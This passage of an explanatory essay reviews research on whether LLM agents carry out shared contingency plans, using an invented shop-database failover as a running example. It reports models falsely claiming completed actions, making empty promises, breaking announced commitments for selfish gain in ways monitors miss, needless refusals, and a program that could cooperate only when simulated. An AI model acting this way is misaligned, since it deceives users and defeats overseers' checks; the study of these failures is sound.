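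Language-model agents don't reliably reach agreement just by talking. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a number and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In 600 runs without a saboteur, the groups succeeded only 41.6% of the time. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%, and most of the groups that failed ran out of time. With the larger of the two models tested, a warning that saboteurs might be present cut success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there weren't any. Both were small models from 2025 (Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters), so stronger models may do better. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that groups of language-model agents can fail to agree even when they meet the condition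 N ≥ 3B + 1, for which a suitable algorithm is known. The developer can avoid this weakness by having an ordinary program run the protocol, so that the models only cast the votes.

A protocol of this kind can still make a wrong decision final. If two of three voters mistake a slow network for a dead database, Paxos will record their decision and the shop will switch unnecessarily.

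## Do language-model agents act when the event arrives?

Voting and commit procedures work only if the agents notice what they are supposed to report. Watcher may read the plan at nine in the morning and be halfway through a sales report at three, when the main database stops responding. Nobody will ask it what the plan requires, so it has to recognize that the plan now applies and stop working on the report.

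Psychologists call this ability to remember to carry out an intention at the right moment *prospective memory*. *Retrospective memory* is the recall of past information, usually in answer to a question. A person can have one without the other. For example, someone who forgets to post a letter on the way home can often still say what the letter was and where the postbox is. So if Gate correctly answers the question "What do you do when Watcher declares a failure?", that doesn't show it will stop writes when a declaration arrives among forty other messages.

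### Knowing the plan and acting on it

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on the same conversations. In one example, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi, talks with an assistant about other things, and then gets ready to get out. The assistant should bring up the cello unprompted. The benchmark's 488 scenarios cover misplaced objects and other passing states, deadlines, rules that users set for themselves, interrupted tasks, and temporary shortcuts in software, such as a disabled security check.

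The researchers extended some of the conversations to as many as 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. When asked directly about the earlier fact, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time at every length. Without the question, it gave the reminder in over 90% of the shortest conversations but in under 40% of the longest. In the longest conversations, then, GPT-4o could still recall the fact when asked but often failed to connect the cue with it.

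GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-5.2 did much better. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.2 gave the reminder in 98.2% of conversations of about 2,500 tokens and in 92.6% of those at 40,000. When the user made an unrelated request in the same message as the cue, the rates fell to 91.6% and 78.3%. A Gate faces a similar situation when it receives "failure declared" and "please also check order 4,012" together.

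Reminders about rules were an exception to the decline. GPT-4o still gave about 90% of them at 100,000 tokens. In these scenarios the cue usually repeats words from the rule, as when a user who has set a limit on takeout orders announces an order. In the scenarios about objects, deadlines and interrupted tasks, over 94% of cues share no content word with the earlier statement. The scenarios also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the shared words helped. But Watcher can easily declare "main database failure", in the plan's own words, instead of writing "the primary looks unhealthy".

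Most of these users never asked for a reminder, whereas the shop's agents have explicit instructions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the user did ask, in general terms, for a warning. For GPT-4.1 and the scenarios about objects and states, the results were:

| | No request for a reminder | Explicit request |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 57.4% | 100% |
| Short conversation, competing request | 25.0% | 60.2% |
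| 40,000 tokens | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| 40,000 tokens, competing request | 13.0% | 40.7% |

An explicit plan is therefore a great help, but it did not make this model dependable in a long and busy session.

Agents are also less likely to act on a cue after a hard task. In another experiment, a reasoning model (Qwen3-235B) had to solve a competition mathematics problem between the user's statement and the cue. It acted on about 76% of cues after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and on about 40% after those that took 50,000. Among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it acted on 47.1% of cues if it had solved the problem and 37.8% if it had not. An agent that is struggling with another task when the database fails may be the least likely to notice.

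### Acting when nothing is due

A model could get a perfect score on these scenarios by reminding the user of everything. TriggerBench therefore includes 289 cases in which the assistant should not bring up the earlier fact. In some, the danger has passed, for example because the taxi driver has already mentioned the cello. In others, the user's action complies with the rule. These cases bring the total to 1,265 tasks, including 488 with a plain cue and 488 in which the cue comes with a competing request. The table gives results for the short conversations.

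| Model | Acts on a plain cue | Acts despite a competing request | Stays silent when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 notice cues but hardly helped it avoid unnecessary reminders, which it still gave in 56% of the cases where nothing was wrong.

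Changing the instructions mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. On a sample of 260 tasks, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty. It then stayed silent in 55.0% of the cases where it should, up from 41.7%, but its success with competing requests fell from 92% to 57%. When they told GPT-4o to be extremely vigilant, it acted on 88% of plain cues, up from 60%, but stayed silent in 53.3% of the cases where it should, down from 88.3%.

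As with the majority vote, false alarms matter more when harmless delays outnumber failures. With ten delays for every failure, an agent with GPT-5.2's rates would make about six false declarations for each correct one. This probably exaggerates the problem, because an unnecessary reminder takes only a few seconds of a user's time, and a model may raise fewer false alarms when its command would close a shop. TriggerBench scores what assistants say and doesn't have them take actions with consequences. A second model, GPT-4o, scored the replies, and its scores matched those of two human annotators on 94% and 93% of a sample of 104.

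### Cues the agent has to look for

In TriggerBench the cue always appears in the conversation. But the shop's database sends Watcher nothing when it fails, so Watcher will learn of the failure only if it checks.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) includes cues of this kind in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to carry on. It also sees a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys, and it may carry out any that are due. Some tasks depend on a time or on something in the scene. Fifteen depend on an event in one of ten hidden channels, such as email or a shipment tracker. The agent sees these channels and the clock only if it asks for them. The score covers 81 tasks.

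The score is F1, which penalises missed tasks and false alarms alike:

> F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + missed)

An agent that does 60 of the 81 tasks on time and raises 20 false alarms gets 120 / (120 + 20 + 21) = 75%.

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in several arrangements. The table gives averages over the models, with false alarms and queries per simulated week.

| Arrangement | F1 | False alarms | Queries |
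|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 25 | 13 |
| Agent keeps a to-do list | 62.8% | 17 | 15 |
| Agent can switch on periodic reminders | 65.1% | 22 | 16 |
| Reminder every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 53 | 22 |
| Reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 61 | 25 |

The paper's abstract understates the best agent's score. It gives 65.1% for an agent using GPT-5.4, but in the detailed results 65.1% is the average of all eight models with optional reminders, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup.

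Hidden cues were by far the hardest. With optional reminders, the agents completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock, but only 10.0% of those that depended on another channel. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to act when a library hold came through, but it never checked the library channel and did not act.

The periodic reminders listed channels worth checking, without indicating whether anything had happened there. Sent every 30 minutes, they raised success on the hidden channels to 15.8%, but more than doubled false alarms compared with the single agent. The apparent advantage of optional reminders also depends heavily on the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the to-do list scores slightly higher, at 65.0% against 64.1%. Each figure comes from one run per model through the same invented week, so small differences mean little.

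The shop can avoid most of this difficulty. An ordinary program can query the database every few seconds and message Watcher if the database hasn't responded for 30 seconds. This makes the hidden cue visible, so Watcher no longer has to remember to check the database.

### Do more watchers help?

Liu and Gabriel also divided the work among three subagents and a coordinator. One subagent looked for events in the scene, another decided which channels to check, and a third looked for cancellations and changes. Each suggested queries to run and tasks that might be due. The system ran all the queries, and the coordinator then chose what to do.

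The group made about 208 queries a week, 16 times as many as a single agent, but the extra information did not lead the coordinator to the right action, and average F1 was only 45.2%. Seven of the eight models did worse in this arrangement than alone, with GPT-5.4 falling from 72.5% to 56.5%. The group did well on tasks that required checking the clock, with a 60.4% success rate, but often missed tasks whose cue was plainly visible in the scene.

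The researchers then replayed the same runs without the coordinator's judgement and let the subagents' suggestions decide.

| Who decides | F1 | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 45.2% | 34 |
| Majority of the subagents | 37.2% | 82 |
| All subagents together | 35.3% | 35 |

This is much worse than suggested by the earlier arithmetic about majority votes, which assumed that every voter judges the same question about equally well. These subagents had different jobs, so a unanimous vote could fail because the subagent that watches for cancellations had no reason to suggest a task. If Watcher, Gate and Standby monitor different things, the shop's developer should combine their reports with a rule that uses each one for its own purpose, rather than count votes.

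The result doesn't show that teams in general are worse at noticing events, because all the subagents saw the same scene, only the coordinator could act, and none of them had any obligation to the others.

### A record of what is pending

Many agents store old conversations outside the model and search them for passages that resemble the current message. This works poorly for triggers. A message that the taxi has arrived doesn't resemble a remark about a cello, so the search may miss the remark when it matters. In TriggerBench, GPT-4.1 got 60.0% of tasks right with the whole conversation in its context and 51.6% with such a search. *ProMemAgent* (2026), a design for assistants that respond to sensor data, tries to address the same weakness by linking related events when it stores them, so that a later cue can lead back to an earlier event.

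One memory system in TriggerBench scored 62.3%, slightly better than the full conversation. It kept a short block of important facts permanently in the model's instructions, so no search was needed. The shop's plan belongs in a block like this because it is short and overlooking it would have serious consequences.

The agent also needs to know which parts of the plan are still outstanding. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) store each intention as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). Fixed rules check triggers that depend on the clock, and a language model judges the others. These records resemble Singh's conditional commitments but have no creditor.

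Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, use a fuller record called Pro-Memory. It contains the goal, any condition for acting, whether the task recurs, and links to the messages on which the intention rests. When something new arrives, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It adds new intentions and attaches any changes to the old ones.
2. It selects the intentions that the new message might affect and rereads the messages linked to them.
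3. For each one, a language model decides whether to act, wait, look up a missing fact, or close the intention because someone has fulfilled or withdrawn it.
4. A last check can block a proposed action that the evidence doesn't support.
5. The system closes a one-time intention only after it has actually issued the action.

The last step matters in the shop because if Gate marked its duty as done when it decided to close the path, and the command never went out, nothing would prompt it to try again. Issuing the command isn't enough either, as Bei and colleagues acknowledge, because the command may fail. The duty should therefore stay open until Gate has tested the path.

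On PM-Bench, Pro-Memory improved all five models that Bei and colleagues tried. The middle column gives the best of six other memory designs.

| Model | F1 without memory | Best other design | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 72.2% | 70.7% |

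Pro-Memory's gain over no memory is large, but its lead over the best alternative is less certain. With the two Claude models, Pro-Memory received feedback from the scoring program after each simulated day, and its competitors did not. In repeated runs on three models without this feedback, its average lead was 1.9 points. For four of the five models, the strongest competitor was a design where a second agent follows the first one's work and decides when to remind it. A developer could give one of the shop's agents that job.

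When the researchers cut the links to the original messages, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 8.5 points lower and its false alarms more than doubled. This supports the earlier advice about Standby's note, which was to store the reason for an action along with the action. Even with the full design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed about a quarter of its tasks. Current models may miss fewer, because the models tested are not recent and the researchers had switched off their extended reasoning.

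### Promises with nothing behind them

An agent can't act on a plan it remembers if it isn't running when the event happens. A typical chatbot runs only when someone writes to it. If it says "I'll remind you tomorrow" but has no way to schedule anything, it can't keep the promise.

*Empty Commitments* defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. The promise may require a tool the agent doesn't have, come due when the agent won't be running, or depend on somebody the agent can't direct. Two other failures also mislead the user. In a false claim, the agent says it has done something it hasn't. In an *unanchored* promise, the agent has the right tool but doesn't call it. In the earlier example, Watcher promised to alert the engineer but didn't set up a check. That promise is unanchored if Watcher has a scheduler and empty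 if it doesn't.

All of these are visible in the agent's reply and its list of tools, so a developer can test for them before any event occurs. The benchmark contains 293 requests, such as "tell me when the test run finishes". About half come from human-written templates, because real chat logs contained almost no suitable requests.

Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies when they had no tools and no information about their runtime. These failures were empty promises (37.2% of all replies) and false claims (8.7%). GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%. However, it also judged all the replies, including its own, and ran with different settings from the small models. The judge counted more failures than human annotators did. A cautious correction lowers the small models' rate to 31.5%, still far above GPT-6.1 Sol's.

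Adding a scheduler lowered the small models' failure rate to 14.8%. Of the promises that then needed a tool call, 7.6% were made without one, excluding replies in which the agent was mainly asking for details. The same figure was 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. That model often asked a question before scheduling anything, which is sensible when a user is present. If the engineer had already gone home, though, the database would be left unwatched.

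The models also promised on behalf of others. When they played a customer-support agent without tools, 27.3% of their promises were like "a colleague will call you back", compared with 1.3% when they played a general assistant. After the researchers added a tool for sending cases to a human team, the judge found no empty promises of this type, though that result assumes the team acts on every case. In the shop, Watcher may tell the engineer "Gate will close the path", but by Burgess's rule only Gate can promise that, and sending Gate a message doesn't make it true.

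The researchers tried three fixes:

- A short paragraph states the facts, for example that the agent runs only when the user writes.
- A set of instructions tells the agent to call the right tool now or else say that it can't help.
- A checking program examines each finished reply, and the model rewrites any that fail.

The table shows the change for the small models in percentage points. A refusal is needless if the agent could have done what it declined.

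| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting looks best, but it never adds the missing tool call. It turns "I'll alert the engineer" into an honest statement that nobody has arranged an alert. The engineer can then make other arrangements, but the database remains unwatched until someone does. The shop's developer should also have a program confirm, at the start of the shift, that Watcher's check exists and points to the right database. No agent in these tests could gain anything by breaking its promise.

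### From one agent to three

Almost all of this evidence concerns single agents. Zhang and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work, and Liu and Gabriel's subagents only advised a coordinator. Berdoz and colleagues studied groups of agents, but those agents had no event to watch for.

Liu and Gabriel's scoring program sorts a single agent's errors into types. Each type has a counterpart in the shop's plan.

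| Error | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Miss | Watcher never declares the failure |
| Late action | Gate closes the path after its ten seconds are up |
| False alarm | Watcher declares a failure during a harmless delay |
| Wrong task | Gate follows the payment plan when the switch is due |
| Outdated instruction | Gate closes the path after the engineer has cancelled |
| Skipped dependency | Standby takes over before Gate has confirmed |

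In a team, one agent's error changes what the next one sees. If Watcher misses the failure, Gate receives no declaration. If Watcher raises a false alarm, Gate receives a valid declaration and is right to act on it.

The chance that at least one agent misses its cue also grows with the length of the chain. Suppose each of the three agents acts on its cue 91.6% of the time, which is GPT-5.2's rate in short conversations with a competing request. If their misses are independent, all three act in 0.916³ = 77% of outages. At 98.2%, the rate for plain cues, all three act in 95%. These rates are for reminders in a chat, so they illustrate the effect of a chain but don't predict how well the shop's agents would perform.

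The developer can bring the agents closer to the easier condition by having a program start a fresh session for Watcher when the timer runs out, containing only the plan and the evidence of the failure. The program can do the same for Gate and Standby when their turns come. No agent then has to remember the plan through hours of other work or choose between the declaration and a sales report. This works for triggers that a program can detect. If the plan should start only when an outage is likely to last, as NIST suggests, a model or a person still has to judge whether it is.

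## Will agents keep to the plan when it costs them?

An agent may remember the plan, notice the trigger and still not act, because acting now conflicts with its goal. So far the shop's agents have all had the same goal. Suppose instead that Gate belongs to a separate company, which earns a commission on every order and has told Gate to maximise that commission. The shop pays the company to take part in the plan, so the company had a good reason to let Gate join. But once the database fails, closing the write path only costs the company money.

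### A reason to intend, but no reason to act

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a pure case of this problem. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you needn't drink the toxin to keep it.

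You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. If you plan to take the money without drinking, the scanner will find no intention to drink. You also can't plan to form the intention now and drop it after midnight, because someone who plans to change their mind doesn't really intend to drink.

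Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. You have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. He concludes that people can't intend whatever they want, just as they can't believe whatever they want.

The intention in this puzzle is unconditional, but Kavka had made similar points about conditional intentions in a 1978 paper on deterrence. A government may want to intend to retaliate if another country attacks, because the intention might prevent the attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating may only add to the destruction. Gate is in a similar position, since its company benefits from the plan every month and loses by it only if the database fails.

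### Is it rational to follow through?

Many philosophers think it is rational not to drink the toxin. Bratman, whose account of shared intention appeared earlier, suggests asking whether you would later regret abandoning the plan, and nobody who already had the million would regret not drinking.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan if adopting it and carrying it out leaves you better off than you would have been without it. For example, someone who becomes a millionaire and is ill for a day is better off than someone who never got the money.

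The two sides compare different things. Suppose the shop pays Gate's company $100 a month to take part, and closing the path during an outage costs the company $40 in commissions.

| What Gate's company does | Result in a month with an outage |
|---|---|
| Never joins the plan | $0 |
| Joins, and Gate closes the path | $60 |
| Joins, and Gate leaves the path open | $100 |

During the outage the $100 is already in the bank, so Bratman's question favours leaving the path open. Gauthier's comparison of the $60 with the $0 implies that Gate should close it.

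If closing the path costs $150, doing so no longer passes Gauthier's test, because Gate's company would lose $50 by keeping its word and would have done better never to join. Yet if an outage happens in only one month out of ten, a policy of joining and always closing the path still earns $85 a month on average. Gauthier had earlier held that a good policy of this kind could justify carrying out even a threat that had failed to deter. By 1994 he had abandoned this view and required that, when the time comes to act, the agent still be better off than if it had never made the commitment.

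Critics of Gauthier object that Gate has a better option during the outage than keeping to the plan, and that nothing it does then can affect the money it has already received. He can reply that an agent known to reason this way would never get the contract. That shows why being reliable is useful, but critics deny that it makes keeping to the plan rational each time the agent would do better by breaking it.

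A developer can avoid the dispute by changing the incentives. Kavka considers several ways to do this, such as signing a legal agreement to give all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, but the shop's contract can include a fine. If Gate's company is fined $200 for leaving the path open, closing it is cheaper even during the outage.

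### Announcements with no penalty

Language models may not reason as these philosophers do, so researchers have tested whether they keep their word when doing so leaves them worse off. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models six one-shot games for three to five players. In each scenario, the prompt stated which action each player, including the model, had publicly announced. The model then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

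Some of these departures did no harm. In one game, each player picks an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own. Suppose a model announces 5 and the lowest announcement from the other players is 2. If the model plays 5, it gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4. If it plays 2 instead, it gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2, and nobody else loses anything.

In another game, each player starts with five tokens and may put any of them into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. If three players all put in five, each ends with 7.5. If one of them announces five but puts in nothing, that player ends with 10 and the other two with 5 each. Shi and colleagues classify departures from an announcement by their effect on the player and on the group, assuming that the other players keep to theirs.

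| Type of departure | Effect on the player | Effect on the group | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No harm | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Harm | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Benefit | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No benefit | 19.3% |

As a baseline, a model that ignored its own announcement would still match it sometimes by chance. It would depart from it in half of the scenarios with two possible actions and five sixths of those with six. Three of the games are of each kind, so its average departure rate would be 66.7%, compared with the observed 56.6%. GPT-5-mini's rates fit this baseline in every game and at every group size, as if its announcements had no effect on its actions. Most other models fell below it, so their announcements probably had some influence.

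A second model read the reasoning behind more than 20,000 broken announcements. In most cases, the reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. A monitor that looks for signs of deliberate deception would therefore miss most of these broken promises.

The results are weaker evidence about contingency plans than the headline figure suggests. Shi and colleagues assigned the models' announcements so that every model had the same choices. They expect that a model that breaks an assigned promise would also break its own, but they didn't test this. The announcements were also unconditional, so they didn't depend on a trigger as a contingency plan does. Breaking one carried no penalty, and the models were instructed to maximise their payout, so a model that broke its announcement may simply have been following instructions.

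### Promises the models made themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) study something closer to a contingency plan in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of a model play a board game in which moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. One player, Red, starts with red chips and the other, Blue, with blue chips, so they often need each other's help. They can agree, for example, that Red will give up a chip when Blue steps on a red square. Red has to keep this promise only if Blue reaches such a square, and the chip would otherwise be worth five points to Red at the end of the game.

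Nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, an average of 32% went unfulfilled when they came due, because the player either chose not to hand over the chips or no longer had the right ones. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B, the highest of the six. Yet a Qwen model had kept its promises most often in the previous experiment, though it may have been a different version. A developer can't infer from one test how a model will treat promises in another setting.

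The researchers also let the players negotiate a contract before the game. A program then transferred the agreed chips automatically, and a player who couldn't supply them scored zero. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with such a contract and 61% without one.

An alternative contract, which consisted of the negotiation in ordinary language, did worse than no contract at all, with 46%. A judge model decided at each move whether the agreement covered it. The players made about as many commitments in this version but proposed fewer than half as many extra trades during the game. When they refused a trade, they usually said the contract made it unnecessary, even though the contract didn't cover everything they needed. A plan can therefore also do harm if it leads agents to stop coordinating on what it leaves out.

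In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games. In these games, each player scores more by acting selfishly, but everyone scores more if all cooperate than if all are selfish. The last column shows how far the average score rose from the score when all are selfish (0%) towards the score when all cooperate (100%).

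| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | One game, with no promises | 7% |
| Reputation | New partners each round, who can see one's recent record | 23% to 32% |
| Repetition | Several rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | A program plays for those who hand over their move, and its rules are public | 70% |
| Contract | Players agree to payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

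In theory, all of these arrangements except the simpler version of reputation can support full cooperation between rational players who care enough about later rounds, but everyone may still stay selfish. The mediator and the contract probably did best because they bind the players, whereas under reputation each model must draw its own conclusions from a partner's history. For the shop, this suggests that a fine collected by a program would work better than a published record of each agent's past behaviour.

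### Programs that read each other's code

An agent can also make a promise credible by letting the other side see the process that will produce the promised action. In the toxin puzzle, this requires an imaginary brain scanner, but one program can read another's code.

Suppose two online shops, North and South, agree to hold a spare server for each other in case either database fails. Each must decide now whether to pay for the server, without knowing what the other has done. Their scores are:

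| | South holds a server | South doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds a server** | 2 each | North 0, South 3 |
| **North doesn't** | North 3, South 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever South does, North gains 1 by not holding a server, and the same is true for South. If both reason this way, they get 1 each when they could have had 2.

Now suppose each shop hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that both submit the same program. It cooperates (holds the server) if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and defects (doesn't hold it) otherwise. If South submits this program, North gets 2 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Neither shop can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*.

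The program makes Velleman's "I will if you will likewise" exact, but it is fragile. The 2016 paper *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that adding even a comment to one program would make the two defect against each other. The agreement would also fail if North and South each wrote their own version.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it would do. But if both do this, North's program runs South's, which runs North's, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small element of chance:

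> With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.

Suppose both shops use this program with ε = 0.1:

1. North's program has a 10% chance of cooperating straight away. Otherwise it runs a copy of South's program.
2. That copy also has a 10% chance of cooperating straight away. Otherwise it runs a copy of North's program.
3. Sooner or later, one of the copies cooperates without running anything.
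4. The program that was running this copy sees the result and cooperates too. So does the one above it, all the way back to the real North.

The chain contains ten programs on average, and about one chain in 200 has more than 50. South's real program goes through its own chain and also cooperates, so both shops get 2.

The small chance of cooperating unconditionally ends the chain and removes the circularity that Roth found in "I will if you will". Without that chance, nothing would settle whether the two programs cooperate.

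South might still hope to do better with a different program. Suppose South's program cooperates with probability p when it faces North's. North's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Each server costs its owner 1 and gives the other shop 2, so South can expect

> 1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε = 0.1, this is 1.2 + 0.8p. South gets 1.2 if it never cooperates and 2 if it always does, so it can't do better than always cooperating. The same holds for any ε below one half. This protection slightly lowers North's average payoff against a rival that always defects, from 1 to 0.9.

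The calculation assumes that South's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could distinguish the two could cooperate in North's simulation and defect in the real game.

### Three programs

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to the shop's three agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain why in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). If each program has to run both of the others, it starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the tenth level would contain more than 350 simulations on average, and the process may never end.

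Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε, which sets how many levels of simulation it may use. Before it runs another program, it removes at least one number from the start of the list, so the simulated program has fewer levels left. A program with no levels left acts without simulating the others. All three programs can then observe what the others would do and still finish.

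Programs can also look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that defects unless it finds such a proof. Two copies of it cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. This method can work even when the programs are written differently, but running a large neural network to see what it does is easier than proving anything about what it will do, which Cooper and colleagues note may be impossible.

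Real agents can rarely see everything about one another, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium.

### Can language models use readable code?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and descriptive class names removed, and 84% of the time with all names replaced by random strings. Newer models may well do better.

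The models did worse on strategies that use chance. Oesterheld's program uses chance, so a model that reads its code may misjudge it, although an ordinary program could still run it.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other and revised them over ten rounds. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program. Copies instructed to use deception where it helped did not do much better than their opponents. The programs mostly read each other's code in the first round. After that, the models relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds.

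The researchers also calculated which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could last, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game, agents told only to maximise their score displaced both. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but these results don't show that agents will settle on it.

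Standby can't be sure what Gate will do from reading Gate's instructions, because a language model can act differently on different occasions under the same instructions. The developer can instead give Gate's part of the switch to a short script that closes the path whenever Watcher declares a failure. Standby can read the script and run it on a test declaration. The commitment is credible only if the script alone controls the path. If Gate's model can also reopen it, Standby can't be sure from the script that the path will stay closed.

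### How often allies keep their promises

States have made conditional commitments for centuries, and historians know the outcomes of many. A defence pact, for instance, commits each member to help any other member that is attacked. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that states kept their alliance promises in 74.5% of the cases from 1816 to 1944 in which a war triggered them. An earlier study put the figure at 27%. Much of the difference comes from reading the treaties more closely. Many treaties oblige a state to help only against a particular enemy or in a particular region, so an ally that stays out of some other war has not broken its promise.

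*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the record to 2003 with updated data and found that allies fulfilled about 50% of their commitments in war. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards.

These figures don't measure how reliable alliances are in general, because wars don't test them at random. An enemy is more likely to attack a country if it expects the country's allies to stay out of the war. In an invented example, 80 of 100 alliances would keep their promises and 20 would not. Enemies can partly tell them apart, so they attack 5% of the reliable ones and 40% of the unreliable ones. That makes four tests of reliable alliances and eight of unreliable ones. Allies would keep their promises in a third of these tests, even though four fifths of all the alliances were reliable.

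There is also a bias in the other direction. Governments may avoid signing treaties they don't expect to keep, so the promises they make may be more reliable than the ones they rejected.

The first bias matters less in the shop. Disks fail whether or not Gate has become unreliable, so ordinary outages give a fairer sample of Gate's behaviour than wars give of an ally's. An attacker who wanted to corrupt the shop's records, however, could wait for a night when Gate had a strong reason to keep the path open.

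### A pledge its maker could revise

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pledged to stop developing more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

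Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the company is declining to cooperate unconditionally.

The case against the change is that competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to pause is most valuable when the company has the most to lose by pausing, and outsiders can't rely on it if the company may withdraw it for that reason. A pledge to pause if rivals also paused would have addressed the company's concern more directly, but each developer would need a way to check whether the others had paused.

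Openly revising a commitment is different from leaving it in place and ignoring it when the trigger occurs. But people who had relied on the pledge could not hold Anthropic to it, because the company could rewrite the policy itself. The shop's plan has a similar gap. Only the engineer may cancel, but the plan doesn't specify who may change its text. If Gate's company could raise the time limit from 30 seconds to an hour the day before an outage, Gate could leave the path open without breaking any promise.

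## Why do plans that were never run fail, and what can testing show?

Even if every agent notices the trigger and is willing to act, a step in the plan may not work. The shop uses its main database all day, so someone soon notices if it breaks. But the shop may need the plan's passwords, scripts and spare copies only during an outage, so they can stop working months before then without anyone noticing. GitLab and GitHub, which host software projects, have each published a detailed account of such a failure.

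### GitLab's missing backups

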